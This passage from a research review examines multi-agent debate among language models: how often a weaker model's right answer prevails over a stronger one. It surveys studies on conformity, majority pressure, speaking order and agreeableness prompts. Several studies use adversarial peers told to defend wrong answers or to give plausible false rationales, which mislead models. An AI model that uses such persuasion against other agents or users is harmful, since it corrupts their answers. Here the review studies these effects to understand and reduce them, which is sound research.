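#### A peer that defends a wrong answer

In the fourth panel, the peer receives the right answer, a plausible wrong one, and instructions to defend the wrong one in every round. Weaker peers had little immediate effect. After one exchange, the stronger receivers dropped right answers in 1.5%, 0.5% and 1.8% of cases in the three maths pairings, and in 4.9% on MuSiQue. But Llama-8B and Llama-70B dropped 25% and 31% when the peer was stronger.

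The weaker peer became more damaging with repetition. By the fourth round on MuSiQue, the adversarial Qwen had lowered the Gemma copies' accuracy by 4.5 points relative to the all-Gemma panel. An adversarial copy of Gemma did more damage, raising corruption by 8.5 points after one exchange and lowering accuracy by 9.5 points by the fourth round. Qwen's low first-round figures suggest that a stronger model doesn't adopt whatever answer a weaker one keeps giving, at least at first.

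### One weaker model against one stronger

Vamosi and Forkert had two models debate yes/no questions from CLadder, a set with three levels of difficulty. The easiest questions are about statistical association, the next about the effect of an intervention, and the hardest about what would have happened in other circumstances. Accuracy rose from 84.16% before debate to 89.41% after it for Qwen3, the stronger model, and from 78.03% to 87.45% for DeepSeek-R1.

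The gains were largest on the hardest questions, at 8.8 points for Qwen3 and 12.1 for DeepSeek-R1. When the two models disagreed, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it made right answers wrong. DeepSeek-R1 conceded more readily, and Qwen3 was better at keeping its right answers.

The extended version of Vamosi and Forkert's paper prints one debate in full. The models were asked whether to study the effect of supply on price using the overall correlation or by comparing cases with similar demand, when nobody can observe demand. Qwen3 favoured the comparison. DeepSeek-R1, the weaker model, objected that this was impossible without data on demand. Qwen3 replied that the question was which method is correct, whether or not anyone can carry it out, and DeepSeek-R1 conceded. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong in this case, so conceding improved its answer.

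#### What the rise from 84% to 89% implies

The accuracy figures allow a lower limit on the prevail rate, but we need to know which questions they cover. Qwen3's final score is 1.96 points above DeepSeek-R1's, which would be 198 questions if both scores covered all 10,112. But the models disagreed at the end on only 148 questions, so the two scores can't both cover the full set. Each most likely covers the debates that the model opened, since Vamosi and Forkert chose the first speaker at random and tracked how the opening answer changed.

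On that reading, Qwen3's opening answer was wrong 15.84% of the time, and debate reduced the errors by a net 5.25 percentage points. On a yes/no question, debate can correct a wrong opening answer only if the other model disagrees with it. So DeepSeek-R1's right answer must have prevailed in at least a third of the cases where Qwen3's opening answer was wrong (5.25 out of 15.84).

DeepSeek-R1 can't have correctly disagreed with Qwen3 more often than Qwen3 was wrong, so its right answer prevailed in at least a third of those disagreements. The true rate is probably higher, because DeepSeek-R1 must have missed some of the same questions and debate also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The lower limit is 40% on the easiest questions, 36% on the middle ones and 31% on the hardest. Qwen3 corrected at least 43% of DeepSeek-R1's errors.

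This is a better result for the weaker model than most of the maths pairings above, but the experiments differ in ways that favour it. DeepSeek-R1 read Qwen3's answer before giving its own and was told to look for flaws. Each model also had one opponent instead of two. Vamosi and Forkert had no control in which a model debated a copy of itself, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering the question.

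The debates involved only one pair of models, and the two are related because DeepSeek built this version of R1 on an older Qwen model. Any errors they shared would have reduced the number of cases in which one model was right and the other wrong.

In the debates, 22.6% of DeepSeek-R1's replies were 100 characters or shorter, sometimes just "yes" or "no", compared with 0.4% of Qwen3's. DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning was about as long as Qwen3's, but little of it appeared in its replies. Vamosi and Forkert think these short replies made DeepSeek-R1 less persuasive even when it was right.

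In 577 debates, the opening model was wrong and stated confidence above 90%, but the debate still ended on the right answer. That total covers both models, and DeepSeek-R1 benefited more often.

### Leaving a wrong majority

Wu and colleagues gave logic puzzles to teams of three or four models. Each character in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The team discusses one character at a time, and every model revises its whole solution after each discussion. Wu and colleagues recorded whether each model was right before and after each discussion, and whether it was in the majority or the minority beforehand.

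When part of a wrong majority, Gemini-2.5-Flash switched to the right answer in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%. Both were among the high performers when working alone. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a low performer, switched in only 3.6% of cases.

In every one of these cases, Flash-Lite and most of its team started with a wrong answer, and Flash-Lite corrected the shared error 3.6% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often weak models abandon right answers under pressure, although the paper describes such models as "almost entirely swayed by the group".

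The 34.4% and 30.0% are closer to the rate at which a weaker model's right answer prevails, because the teammate outside the majority may have been a weaker model with the right answer. But they also include cases where the whole team was wrong and no one dissented. They may also include cases where the dissenter gave a different wrong answer, since there were three possible roles.

Wu and colleagues found that models in the minority kept right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. They interpreted this as a bias towards a model's own first answer. Such a bias would help a correct model in the minority keep its answer, but it would also make the majority harder to persuade.

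Across 745 debates, whether a weak or a strong model started in the minority made no measurable difference to the team's final accuracy. A weak model starting in the minority reduced agreement within the team about half as much as a strong one did. Weak dissenters may have given in sooner, but the analysis doesn't separate cases where the dissenter was right from cases where it was wrong.

Wu and colleagues also had another model, which knew the solution, rate the soundness of each argument. On puzzles with eight characters, teammates ended up right 93% of the time when GPT-4.1-mini, a weak model, had given a sound argument, and 80% of the time when the stronger GPT-5-mini had given one.

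A weak model's good argument can therefore still persuade its teammates. But the difference may be due more to the listeners than to the speaker, because GPT-4.1-mini's teammates included the strong Gemini-2.5-Flash, whereas GPT-5-mini was the strongest member of its own mixed team. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models are poor judges of the arguments they read.

### The rates side by side

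The figures below shouldn't be averaged, because they count different events. Only the rows labeled "right" are limited to cases where the dissenting answer was correct. The limits in the Xiong and Vamosi rows, and the hold rates, are calculated from the published scores.

| Source | Who dissented | Against | Task | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | ChatGPT, right or wrong | one GPT-4 | e-CARE; PIQA | disputes in which GPT-4 conceded | 7.6%; 10.6% |
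| Xiong and colleagues | ChatGPT, right | one GPT-4 | e-CARE | GPT-4 conceded | at most 24% |
| Xiong and colleagues | LLaMA, right or wrong | one ChatGPT | e-CARE; PIQA | disputes in which ChatGPT conceded | 39.9%; 32.1% |
| Nilayam and colleagues | Qwen-7B, right | two Gemma-3-12B | MATH-hard | a stronger copy is right after one exchange | 14.7% |
| Nilayam and colleagues | GPT-4.1, right | two Gemini-2.5-Flash | MATH-hard | same | 32.5% |
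| Nilayam and colleagues | Llama-8B, right | two Qwen-7B | GSM8K | same | 36.9% |
| Nilayam and colleagues | Qwen-7B, right | two Gemma-3-12B | MuSiQue | same | 62.5% |
| Nilayam and colleagues | two GPT-4.1, right | one Gemini-2.5-Flash | MATH-hard | a weaker copy holds after one exchange | 76% |
| Nilayam and colleagues | two Qwen-7B, right | one Gemma-3-12B | MATH-hard | same | 69% |
| Nilayam and colleagues | two Llama-8B, right | one Qwen-7B | GSM8K | same | 16% |
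| Vamosi and Forkert | DeepSeek-R1, right, after reading Qwen3's answer | one Qwen3 | CLadder | the debate's final answer is right | at least 33% |
| Wu and colleagues | any teammate, or nobody | a wrong majority | logic puzzles | a member of that majority becomes right: Gemini-2.5-Flash; GPT-5-mini; Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 34.4%; 30.0%; 3.6% |

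## Why do weaker models give up right answers?

The capability gap poorly predicts which models give up their answers. Experiments that vary one condition at a time point to other causes. Some answers are so unstable that a model changes them when asked the same question again. Models abandon others in response to the number of opposing answers, a plausible argument, or a label that ranks the other speaker higher. Few of these experiments pair a weaker model with a stronger one, so most measure the pressures a weaker model would face when it disagrees, not how often it would give in.

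### Answers that change without any discussion

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. They kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave them 5,200 first answers. From each first answer they ran three separate second rounds:

- the copy reconsidered its answer without seeing any peer
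- the copy also saw which answers its peers had chosen
- the copy saw its peers' answers and their reasoning

The model changed 37% of its answers even with no peers. Of the answers it kept in that condition, it switched 29.3% to a peer's answer once it saw what its peers had chosen.

Both shares include right and wrong answers. Of the 5,200 first answers, 1,918 were right and 3,282 were wrong, and the published counts show what happened to each group. The table lists each change under the mildest condition that produced it.

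| What was enough to change the answer | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 452 (23.6%) | 727 (22.2%) |
| Seeing peers' answers | 295 (15.4%) | 349 (10.6%) |
| Seeing peers' reasoning as well | 166 (8.7%) | 146 (4.4%) |

Half of the 913 lost right answers therefore needed no peer.

Copies of one model disagreed on these questions, so GPT-4o was probably unsure of them, and its answers to ordinary questions should be steadier. The wording of the request also matters. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, 8.8% of answers changed when the prompt neutrally asked for an answer again and 16.7% when it asked the model to reconsider. The rate also varies widely between models. Without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its MMLU-Pro answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

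All five copies were equally able, so the experiment didn't include a weaker model. Instability probably makes a weaker model lose more of its right answers, because it guessed or nearly missed more of them. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which larger models conformed less but still gave in on questions near the limit of their ability. A weaker model reaches that limit on easier questions.

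### One peer with a fixed wrong answer

Hao and colleagues tested what an argument adds to a bare answer by changing only how a single peer presented the same wrong answer to the same question. The peer named the answer, asserted that it was correct, added general text that did not help solve the question, or gave a plausible but false rationale specific to the question. Another model wrote these messages in advance. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

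| What the peer wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible wrong rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

All three models followed the peer more often when it gave a false rationale than when it gave only its answer, by 17 to 31 points. The general text, which explained nothing, had no consistent effect. It made GPT-4o more likely to follow the peer and DeepSeek less likely.

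None of these rates describes ordinary discussion. Hao and colleagues chose the 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had shown signs of dropping a right answer after reading its peers' reasoning, which may be why GPT-4o's rates are so much higher than the other models'. They also presented the right answer to the model as its own earlier answer, but the copy had actually given that answer in only 253 cases. The rationales were also longer than the other messages, so some of their effect may come from length.

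### Being outnumbered

A weaker model in a panel of three often faces two opponents with the same wrong answer. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, set out a mathematical argument for why repetition alone can win. They treat each reply as the product of an underlying idea that the model infers from its prompt, such as a way of solving the problem. When a model has read the question and *n* replies, the weight of each possible idea is proportional to

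P(idea) × P(question | idea) × P(reply 1 | idea) × … × P(reply *n* | idea).

Each reply multiplies the odds in favour of the ideas that make that reply more likely. Suppose the question alone favours the right idea by 10 to 1, and each wrong reply is twice as likely under the wrong idea as under the right one. After three identical wrong replies, the right idea still leads by 10 to 8, but after four it trails by 10 to 16. The model's own earlier right answer is just one more reply, so if it counts as much as each wrong one, it takes only one more wrong reply to make the model switch.

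They prove that as the number of similar replies grows, the weight of every competing idea shrinks towards zero relative to the shared one. In the limit, the model's next reply depends only on the shared idea, not on the question. They also prove that the group's expected accuracy falls as more members share the same misconception.

The multiplication makes sense only if each reply is new evidence. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, so ten matching replies from them may be little more evidence than one. The theorem also doesn't give the number of replies needed to sway a real model. When Estornell and Liu showed GPT-3.5 and three small open models eleven replies, the models became more likely to give the majority's answer as the majority grew. Estornell and Liu had picked that answer at random, so the test measures how readily models follow a majority, not how often they abandon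 right answers.

Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o four constructed peers and varied how many were right. Its accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. They also tried to predict when a copy would drop a right answer it had held steadily without peers. The size of the largest group giving the same wrong answer was a better predictor than the copy's confidence.

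The number of misleading peers needed to lower a model's accuracy seems to depend on the model. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one model made a final decision after seeing the opinions of five peers, some of whom had been told to argue for a wrong answer. Most models lost little accuracy with one or two misleading peers but a lot once there were three. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smaller models, lost accuracy with just one.

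#### Following the most common answer

*The Cost of Consensus* measures a form of conformity it calls "modal sycophancy", the rate at which a copy of a model adopts the most common answer among its peers in the previous round, whether or not that answer is right. In teams of ten, the rate ranged from 26.5% for Ministral on maths problems to 85.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on science and logic questions. On the maths problems, Qwen's rate was nearly as high when each copy read two peers (69.4%) as when it read all nine (73.4%).

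A model can have a high rate of joining the majority without losing many right answers, because the most common answer is often right. Where Qwen's rate was 85.5%, its copies dropped only 12.9% of their right answers. The lowest rate was Ministral's on the maths problems, where it dropped 70% of its right answers, so most of those losses can't have come from joining the majority.

A control in the same experiment suggests that unrelated text also lowers accuracy. Some Ministral copies received reasoning about other problems in place of their peers' work on the question. Accuracy was 48.3% when the copies revised alone, 31.3% when they read the irrelevant reasoning and 20.7% when they read their real peers' work. Well over half of the drop therefore occurred even with irrelevant text. Because that text was still coherent mathematics, the control doesn't separate the effect of a longer prompt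 from distraction by its content.

### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found that models gave up right answers to unanimous peers more often than they gave up wrong ones. Four open models with seven to nine billion parameters answered 2,500 questions alone and then saw short statements from six simulated peers, such as "I think this answer is (B)". When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models changed 62.9% of their right answers to wrong ones (*harmful revision*), against 15.6% when the peers were split. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers (*beneficial revision*), against 32.7% with split peers. Unanimity therefore raised harmful revision by 47.3 percentage points and beneficial revision by 18.8.

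They offer two reasons for caution. The models' peers gave only bare answers, which may be enough to make a model abandon a right answer but not to correct a mistaken method. The two rates also cover different questions. Harmful revision is measured on questions the model first answered correctly, and beneficial revision on questions it first missed, which are probably harder.

The split-peer baseline adds to the imbalance. Three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer started with three times as many votes as any other. That support kept harmful revision low and corrected some wrong answers before the comparison began. Without the baseline, the gap is much smaller, at 62.9% versus 51.5%.

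The four models behind these averages also behaved very differently. When its peers were unanimous, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% of its right answers and corrected 5.0% of its wrong ones. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed about 44% of their answers even when all six peers said they were unsure, the same instability that Hao and colleagues measured in GPT-4o.

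Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) ran a similar test in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, using models of different sizes from the same families. Six peers again gave a unanimous answer, but the researchers compared each model's answers with the ones it gave alone instead of with those it gave in a split group.

| Model | Right answers abandoned to wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers |
|---|---|---|
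| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 35.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 29.0% |

Six of these seven models were easier to correct than to mislead. The small models yielded more often than the large ones, but their main weakness was that they yielded to right and wrong peers at nearly the same rate. Llama3-8B accepted right corrections 1.2 times as often as wrong ones, compared with 2.4 times for Llama3-70B.

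Hao and colleagues also found that wrong answers were corrected more often than right ones were dropped, once they made the comparison fairer. Nearly half of GPT-4o's stable wrong answers had no peer with the right answer, so the model could not have corrected them by adopting a peer's answer. The researchers therefore counted only wrong answers with at least one right peer, and matched them to right answers with the same number of supporters in the group. After seeing the peers' answers, copies of the model corrected 33.1% of the wrong answers and dropped 24.4% of the right ones. The claim that models are easier to mislead than to correct therefore holds for some small models under unanimous pressure, but not for language models in general.

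### Deference to ability

A weaker model might also give up its answer because it detects that the other model is better. In a master's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) paired GPT-3.5-turbo with the more capable GPT-4.1-nano. Each model rated a film review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), received information about its partner and both ratings, and could then revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring when its rating moved towards its partner's by more than 0.01. He ran about 500 trials of each arrangement.

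| What the models read about rank | GPT-4.1-nano deferred | GPT-3.5-turbo deferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano is senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo is senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Both have equal rank | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| Nothing | 75.8% | 75.4% |

GPT-3.5-turbo deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its rank. Barkett suggests that the models have some implicit sense of their relative ability, and that the weaker one therefore treats a disagreement as a sign that it may be wrong.

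The rest of the table makes it hard to accept that the weaker model detected the stronger one. If it had, the two should have behaved differently without any labels, but GPT-4.1-nano deferred just as often unless it was told that it was the senior expert. Each model also had little to go on, because it saw only a number from its partner's work.

GPT-4.1-nano also deferred more to GPT-3.5-turbo (about 76%) than to a copy of itself with equal rank (about 43%). Two copies probably gave the same or nearly the same rating more often than two different models did, so they had less room to revise toward each other. This may explain the 34-point difference, which Barkett attributes to capability. The thesis doesn't measure whether any revision made a rating more accurate, so it can't show that a model gave up a right answer.

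Rank did affect deference when the instructions stated it explicitly. Between two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, the one labeled a junior trainee deferred in 59.2% of trials and the senior one in 24.1%. In a pilot, descriptions of credentials alone produced a gap of only 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Barkett concludes that the models were following an instruction about whose judgment counted rather than inferring anything from their partner's background.

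More recent models differ in how they respond to the rank of the person challenging them, but the differences don't follow model strength. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), models acting as auditors had to defend an estimate against challenges from people in various roles. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku changed their estimates significantly more for a partner in the firm than for a peer. GPT-6 Astra didn't change its estimate for a peer or for a chief financial officer. Across all the models, the differences followed neither size nor the amount of reasoning.

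#### Recognising ability or responding to the text?

Without labels, a model can judge a peer only by what the peer writes. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) had larger and smaller models argue about contested subjects such as basic income. After each turn, a neutral GPT-4o picked the more persuasive speaker. It picked the speaker in favour in 74.3% of turns when that speaker was the larger model, and in 39.8% when the larger model spoke against. It still picked a single large model arguing in favour in 66.3% of turns against two small ones. These subjects have no right answer, and the listener was a strong model. But the experiment shows that larger models argue more persuasively, which could draw a weaker model away from a right answer as easily as from a wrong one.

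Ko and colleagues tested something closer to that. When Qwen2.5-7B made the final decision, its accuracy fell further if its three misleading peers were larger or more capable models, even though it read only their opinions and rationales, with no titles attached. But accuracy also fell as a single misleading peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, although the answer was just as wrong. On several tasks, Qwen2.5-14B misled the Qwen models more than GPT-4o did, whereas a model that recognised ability should have followed GPT-4o most. Ko and colleagues think a familiar style makes an argument more persuasive.

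A peer's record is better evidence of its ability than its style is, but small models made little use of that record. Weng and colleagues had six peers answer several earlier questions correctly before they all gave a wrong answer. Llama3-70B dropped 44.4% of its right answers when the peers had this record and 14.7% when they didn't. Llama3-8B dropped slightly fewer with the record than without it (54.6% against 61.1%), as did Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Gemma2-27B also yielded less to peers with a good record, so size isn't the whole explanation.

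The remaining possibility is that weaker models hold their own answers less firmly. The unanimous-peer test supports this, because small and large models read the same kind of scripted messages and the small ones gave in far more often. But the models' stated confidence doesn't explain this well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked groups of model judges to discuss which side had won a debate. In groups of identical judges, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than judges who were wrong switched to the right one, even when the judges who were right had reported more confidence. The opposite happened in groups of different models.

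The evidence therefore fits the view that weaker models change their answers easily, in response to length, repetition and plausible reasoning. I found no comparable evidence that they recognise when a partner is stronger.

### When giving way is a mistake

Yielding can be rational, because a weaker model that disagrees with a stronger one is usually wrong. The weaker model should keep its answer only if it has further evidence, which it could get by checking the working. In the invented example of 100 questions, the check would have to be about 2.9 times as likely to pass a right answer as a wrong one to justify keeping the answer.

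The models had less reason to defer in most of these experiments, because nobody told them which of them had the better record. Adding opponents doesn't strengthen that reason much if they are copies of one model. A model also shouldn't give an argument it can test the same weight as one it has to take on trust.

A model should be able to test an argument about grade-school maths, but Llama-8B did badly at this. In Nilayam and colleagues' panels, it dropped 84% of its right answers when Qwen-7B was wrong and adopted 78.5% of Qwen's right ones, so it followed Qwen at least as readily when Qwen was mistaken. Llama had just solved the problems it then got wrong, so it had less reason to copy Qwen than a model that knew Qwen's record but couldn't do the sums. Qwen was far more selective about adopting Llama's answers.

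Ministral's losses on harder maths are also hard to justify. When its copies reviewed their own work alone, their accuracy rose from 24.7% to 48.3%, so they could find some of their mistakes. When they saw their peers' work, they ended up less accurate than a single copy had been at the start.

Yielding to peers sometimes helps. On the questions where GPT-4o's copies disagreed, the average copy scored 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading its peers' reasoning. But majority voting scored 77.35% across all 4,900 questions in both cases, because the switches corrected as many group decisions as they spoiled.

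A model that resists pressure from its peers can also hold on to wrong answers. Gemma-2-9B kept more than four fifths of its right answers against six wrong peers, but it also kept a wrong answer 95% of the time against six right peers.

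## When does a stronger model accept a weaker model's correction?

When a weaker model keeps its right answer, the joint answer usually improves only if the stronger model switches to it. The stronger model has good reason not to switch, because a weaker model that disagrees with it is usually wrong. The conditions that matter are therefore those that make the stronger model accept more right corrections without accepting more wrong ones.

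### Answers that can be demonstrated

Research on human groups suggests a prediction for language models. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin spent decades comparing what group members knew with the answers their groups gave. He found that a right answer needs less support when its holder can show that it is right. On mathematical problems, one correct member is usually enough. On vocabulary or general-knowledge questions, a group usually needs two. On matters of judgement, where nobody can prove an answer, groups mostly follow the majority.

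In 1986, Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

- the members share a system of concepts, such as the rules of arithmetic
- they have enough information to solve the problem
- the members who are wrong can recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it
- the members who are right have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it

For a weaker model to correct a stronger one, it has to demonstrate the right answer, and the stronger model has to recognise it. If Laughlin's finding applied to language models, a lone weaker model with the right answer would nearly always prevail on arithmetic, less often on questions that require combining several facts, and least often on common-sense questions.

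In the panels that Nilayam and colleagues ran, stronger models accepted a weaker model's right answer at most 37% of the time on maths but 62.5% of the time on MuSiQue's multi-step fact questions, even though the maths answers were easier to check.

Being able to check answers seems instead to have protected the stronger models from wrong corrections. Across the three maths pairings, a weaker peer raised the stronger copies' recovery by an average of 7.33 points and their corruption by only 0.76. On MuSiQue, it raised both by more than 9 points.

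The one pair tested on both kinds of question suggests a simpler explanation. Gemma-3-12B accepted Qwen-7B's right corrections about four times as often on MuSiQue as on maths, and it accepted the wrong ones about four times as often too. Gemma was less likely to accept any correction on maths, but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

The results differ again on common-sense questions. In Xiong and colleagues' debates on everyday causes, GPT-4 accepted at most 24% of ChatGPT's right answers. Wynn and colleagues found that discussion always lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. *Minority Sentinel* gives a possible reason. When its panels split two against one on that test, the lone member was right 47.0% of the time, so following the majority was hardly better than following the dissenter. But on WinoGrande, a common-sense test that asks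 what a pronoun refers to, the lone member was right only 14.0% of the time. These lone members could be stronger or weaker than the others.

Support from other models in the group mattered even when an answer could be proved. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, models that began in a majority with the right answer ended with that answer more than 97% of the time, while strong models that began in a majority with the wrong answer ended with the right one in only about a third of cases.

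No experiment here tested the same pair of models on all three kinds of question, so some of these differences between tasks may be due to the models.

### Pointing to the faulty step

A correction is easiest to check when it identifies the mistake. Suppose a shop raises the price of an 80-dollar coat by 25% and later takes 20% off the new price. The stronger model subtracts 20 from 25, adds 5% to the original price and answers 84 dollars. The weaker model correctly answers 80 dollars.

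If the weaker model sends only its answer, the stronger model gets no information except that a less accurate model disagrees. In the earlier invented example of 100 questions, the stronger model was right in 23 of the 31 cases where exactly one of the two models was right. With nothing else to go on, it should keep its own answers and score 84.

Now suppose the weaker model writes that the discount applies to the raised price of 100 dollars, so it is 20 dollars, not 16. The stronger model can check this with one multiplication. It had taken 20% of 80, but in the question, the discount comes off the new price, so the right calculation is 100 − 20 = 80. The weaker model's record no longer matters, because the stronger model has tested the claim itself.

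A wrong objection should fail the same test. In the earlier example, if the stronger model accepted 90% of right objections and 10% of wrong ones, it would gain 7.2 correct answers per 100 questions and lose 2.3, a net gain of 4.9 of the 8 points available.

Real models fall short of this for at least two reasons. First, Hao and colleagues found that plausible false rationales also persuade models, so a model may accept an objection without testing it. Second, the weaker model has to find the mistake and explain it. DeepSeek-R1's replies in Vamosi and Forkert's debates were very short, which probably made it lose some arguments it should have won.

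Some disputed steps also can't be recalculated. If two models disagree about where a film director was born and neither can look it up, pointing to that step shows the stronger model where they differ but not which one is right.

### Who speaks first

Du and colleagues introduced a procedure in which all the models revise at once. Many systems have them take turns instead, so one model can influence a second before the second has answered. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured how much taking turns changes the result.

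Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The models responded in a fixed order for four rounds, and each read everything written before its turn, so only the first model's opening answer was independent. The team's final answer was decided by a majority vote over the last round's answers.

Xu and colleagues tested ten pairs of models. The stronger model in each pair was Gemini-2.5-Flash or Gemini-3-Flash, and the weaker one was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4-Scout, Mistral-Small or Ministral-14B. Each pair answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four tests, once with the stronger model speaking first and once with it speaking last.

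The measure of influence covers only the questions on which the two models gave different answers when working alone and the team ended with one of those two answers, about 45% of all questions. The stronger model's influence is the share of these on which the team ended with its answer.

| | Stronger model speaks first | Stronger model speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements won by the stronger model | 79.8% | 58.8% |
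| Disagreements won by the weaker pair | 20.2% | 41.2% |
| Team accuracy | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Speaking first gave the stronger model a 21-point advantage in influence and raised the team's accuracy by 2.3 points. Alone, the stronger models averaged 62.3% accuracy and the weaker ones 41.3%. Teams beat the stronger model alone in both speaking orders, but Xu and colleagues had no teams made up only of copies of the stronger model, which would have shown how much of the gain came from repeated attempts.

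#### The effect of the capability gap

Speaking order mattered most when the models were close in ability. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the average capability gap is about 21 points. When the stronger model spoke last, its influence rose by 0.90 points for each extra point of gap. The advantage of speaking first shrank by 0.385 points for each extra point.

With a gap of 10 points, the stronger language model wins about 49% of disagreements under the fitted model if it speaks last and 74% if it speaks first. With a gap of 35 points, it wins about 71% if it speaks last and 87% if it speaks first. The accuracy advantage of letting the stronger model speak first didn't change measurably with the gap.

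Speaking order had a large effect on the pair closest in accuracy, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. Flash was only about 8 percentage points more accurate across the four tests. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, Flash won 80% of their disagreements when it spoke first and 22% when it spoke last.

#### Order and checkability

Xu and colleagues report influence separately for each test, and the differences fit Laughlin's idea better than the reception rates did.

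| Test | Stronger model wins when first | Stronger model wins when last | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) | 81.4% | 73.3% | 8.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions in many subjects) | 82.2% | 63.2% | 19.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 74.8% | 53.6% | 21.1 |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 81.1% | 45.2% | 35.8 |

Speaking order mattered least on algebra, where a model can rework the problem no matter who spoke first. It mattered most on SuperGPQA, where many questions depend on specialist knowledge. The tests also differ in difficulty and in the gap between the models, so how easily a model can check an answer may not be the only cause.

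#### What this means for a weaker model

Influence measures how often a model's answer wins, whether or not that answer is right. When the weaker pair spoke first instead of last, its answer won on roughly 9 or 10 more questions in every 100, but team accuracy fell by 2.3 points. If the speaking order did not change the outcome on the other questions, the weaker pair was right in at most 3 or 4 of those extra wins. Speaking first therefore helps a weaker model's right answers win, but it helps its wrong answers at least as much.

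A weaker model that speaks last faces a different problem, because it could abandon its right answer after reading a stronger model's wrong one. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the stronger model did this after reading weaker models' answers. The question asked how engineers choose the size of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to its shaft. Working alone, Gemini-2.5-Flash correctly chose the shaft's diameter. Speaking after two copies of Flash-Lite that had chosen the key's thickness, it chose thickness too and never mentioned its own answer.

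These results come from pairs of weaker copies that probably agreed with each other most of the time. Xu and colleagues didn't test a single weaker model against one stronger model. A lone weaker model speaking first would probably have less influence than two.

Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which models answered independently and only the order of their answers in the prompt changed. Answers placed later had more influence.

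#### Making the stronger model harder or easier to persuade

Xu and colleagues then tried to restore the stronger model's influence when it spoke last. They added instructions based on agreeableness, one of the Big Five personality traits. In the low-agreeableness version, they told a model to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. In the high-agreeableness version, they told it to accommodate others and move towards compromise.

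| Instruction (stronger model speaks last) | Disagreements won by the stronger model | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Stronger model resists | 68.4% | 68.1% |
| Stronger model accommodates | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| Weaker pair resists | 54.0% | 64.0% |
| Weaker pair accommodates | 62.6% | 66.4% |
| Stronger model resists, weaker pair accommodates | 71.4% | 67.2% |

Telling the stronger model to resist recovered most of the accuracy it had lost by speaking last. Telling it to accommodate led the team to choose the weaker pair's answer in more than half of the disagreements, and the team became less accurate than the stronger model alone. The instruction to accommodate evidently made the model accept more corrections without making it much better at telling which ones were right.

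Telling the weaker models to accommodate didn't help either. When the stronger model was told to resist and the two weaker models were told to accommodate, the stronger model won more disagreements than when it alone had an instruction, but accuracy was about a point lower. A stronger model told to resist still gave way in almost a third of disagreements, and some of those corrections were evidently worth accepting.

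Xu and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler prompt that only named the personality trait. Accuracy was again highest when the stronger model was resistant, though they checked this with just one pair of models.

### Do recent models change their minds at all?

The models in the maths and speaking-order experiments are no longer the strongest available. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, tested newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The models discussed 50 survey questions about political and social issues in groups of two or three, made up of either copies of one model or different models.

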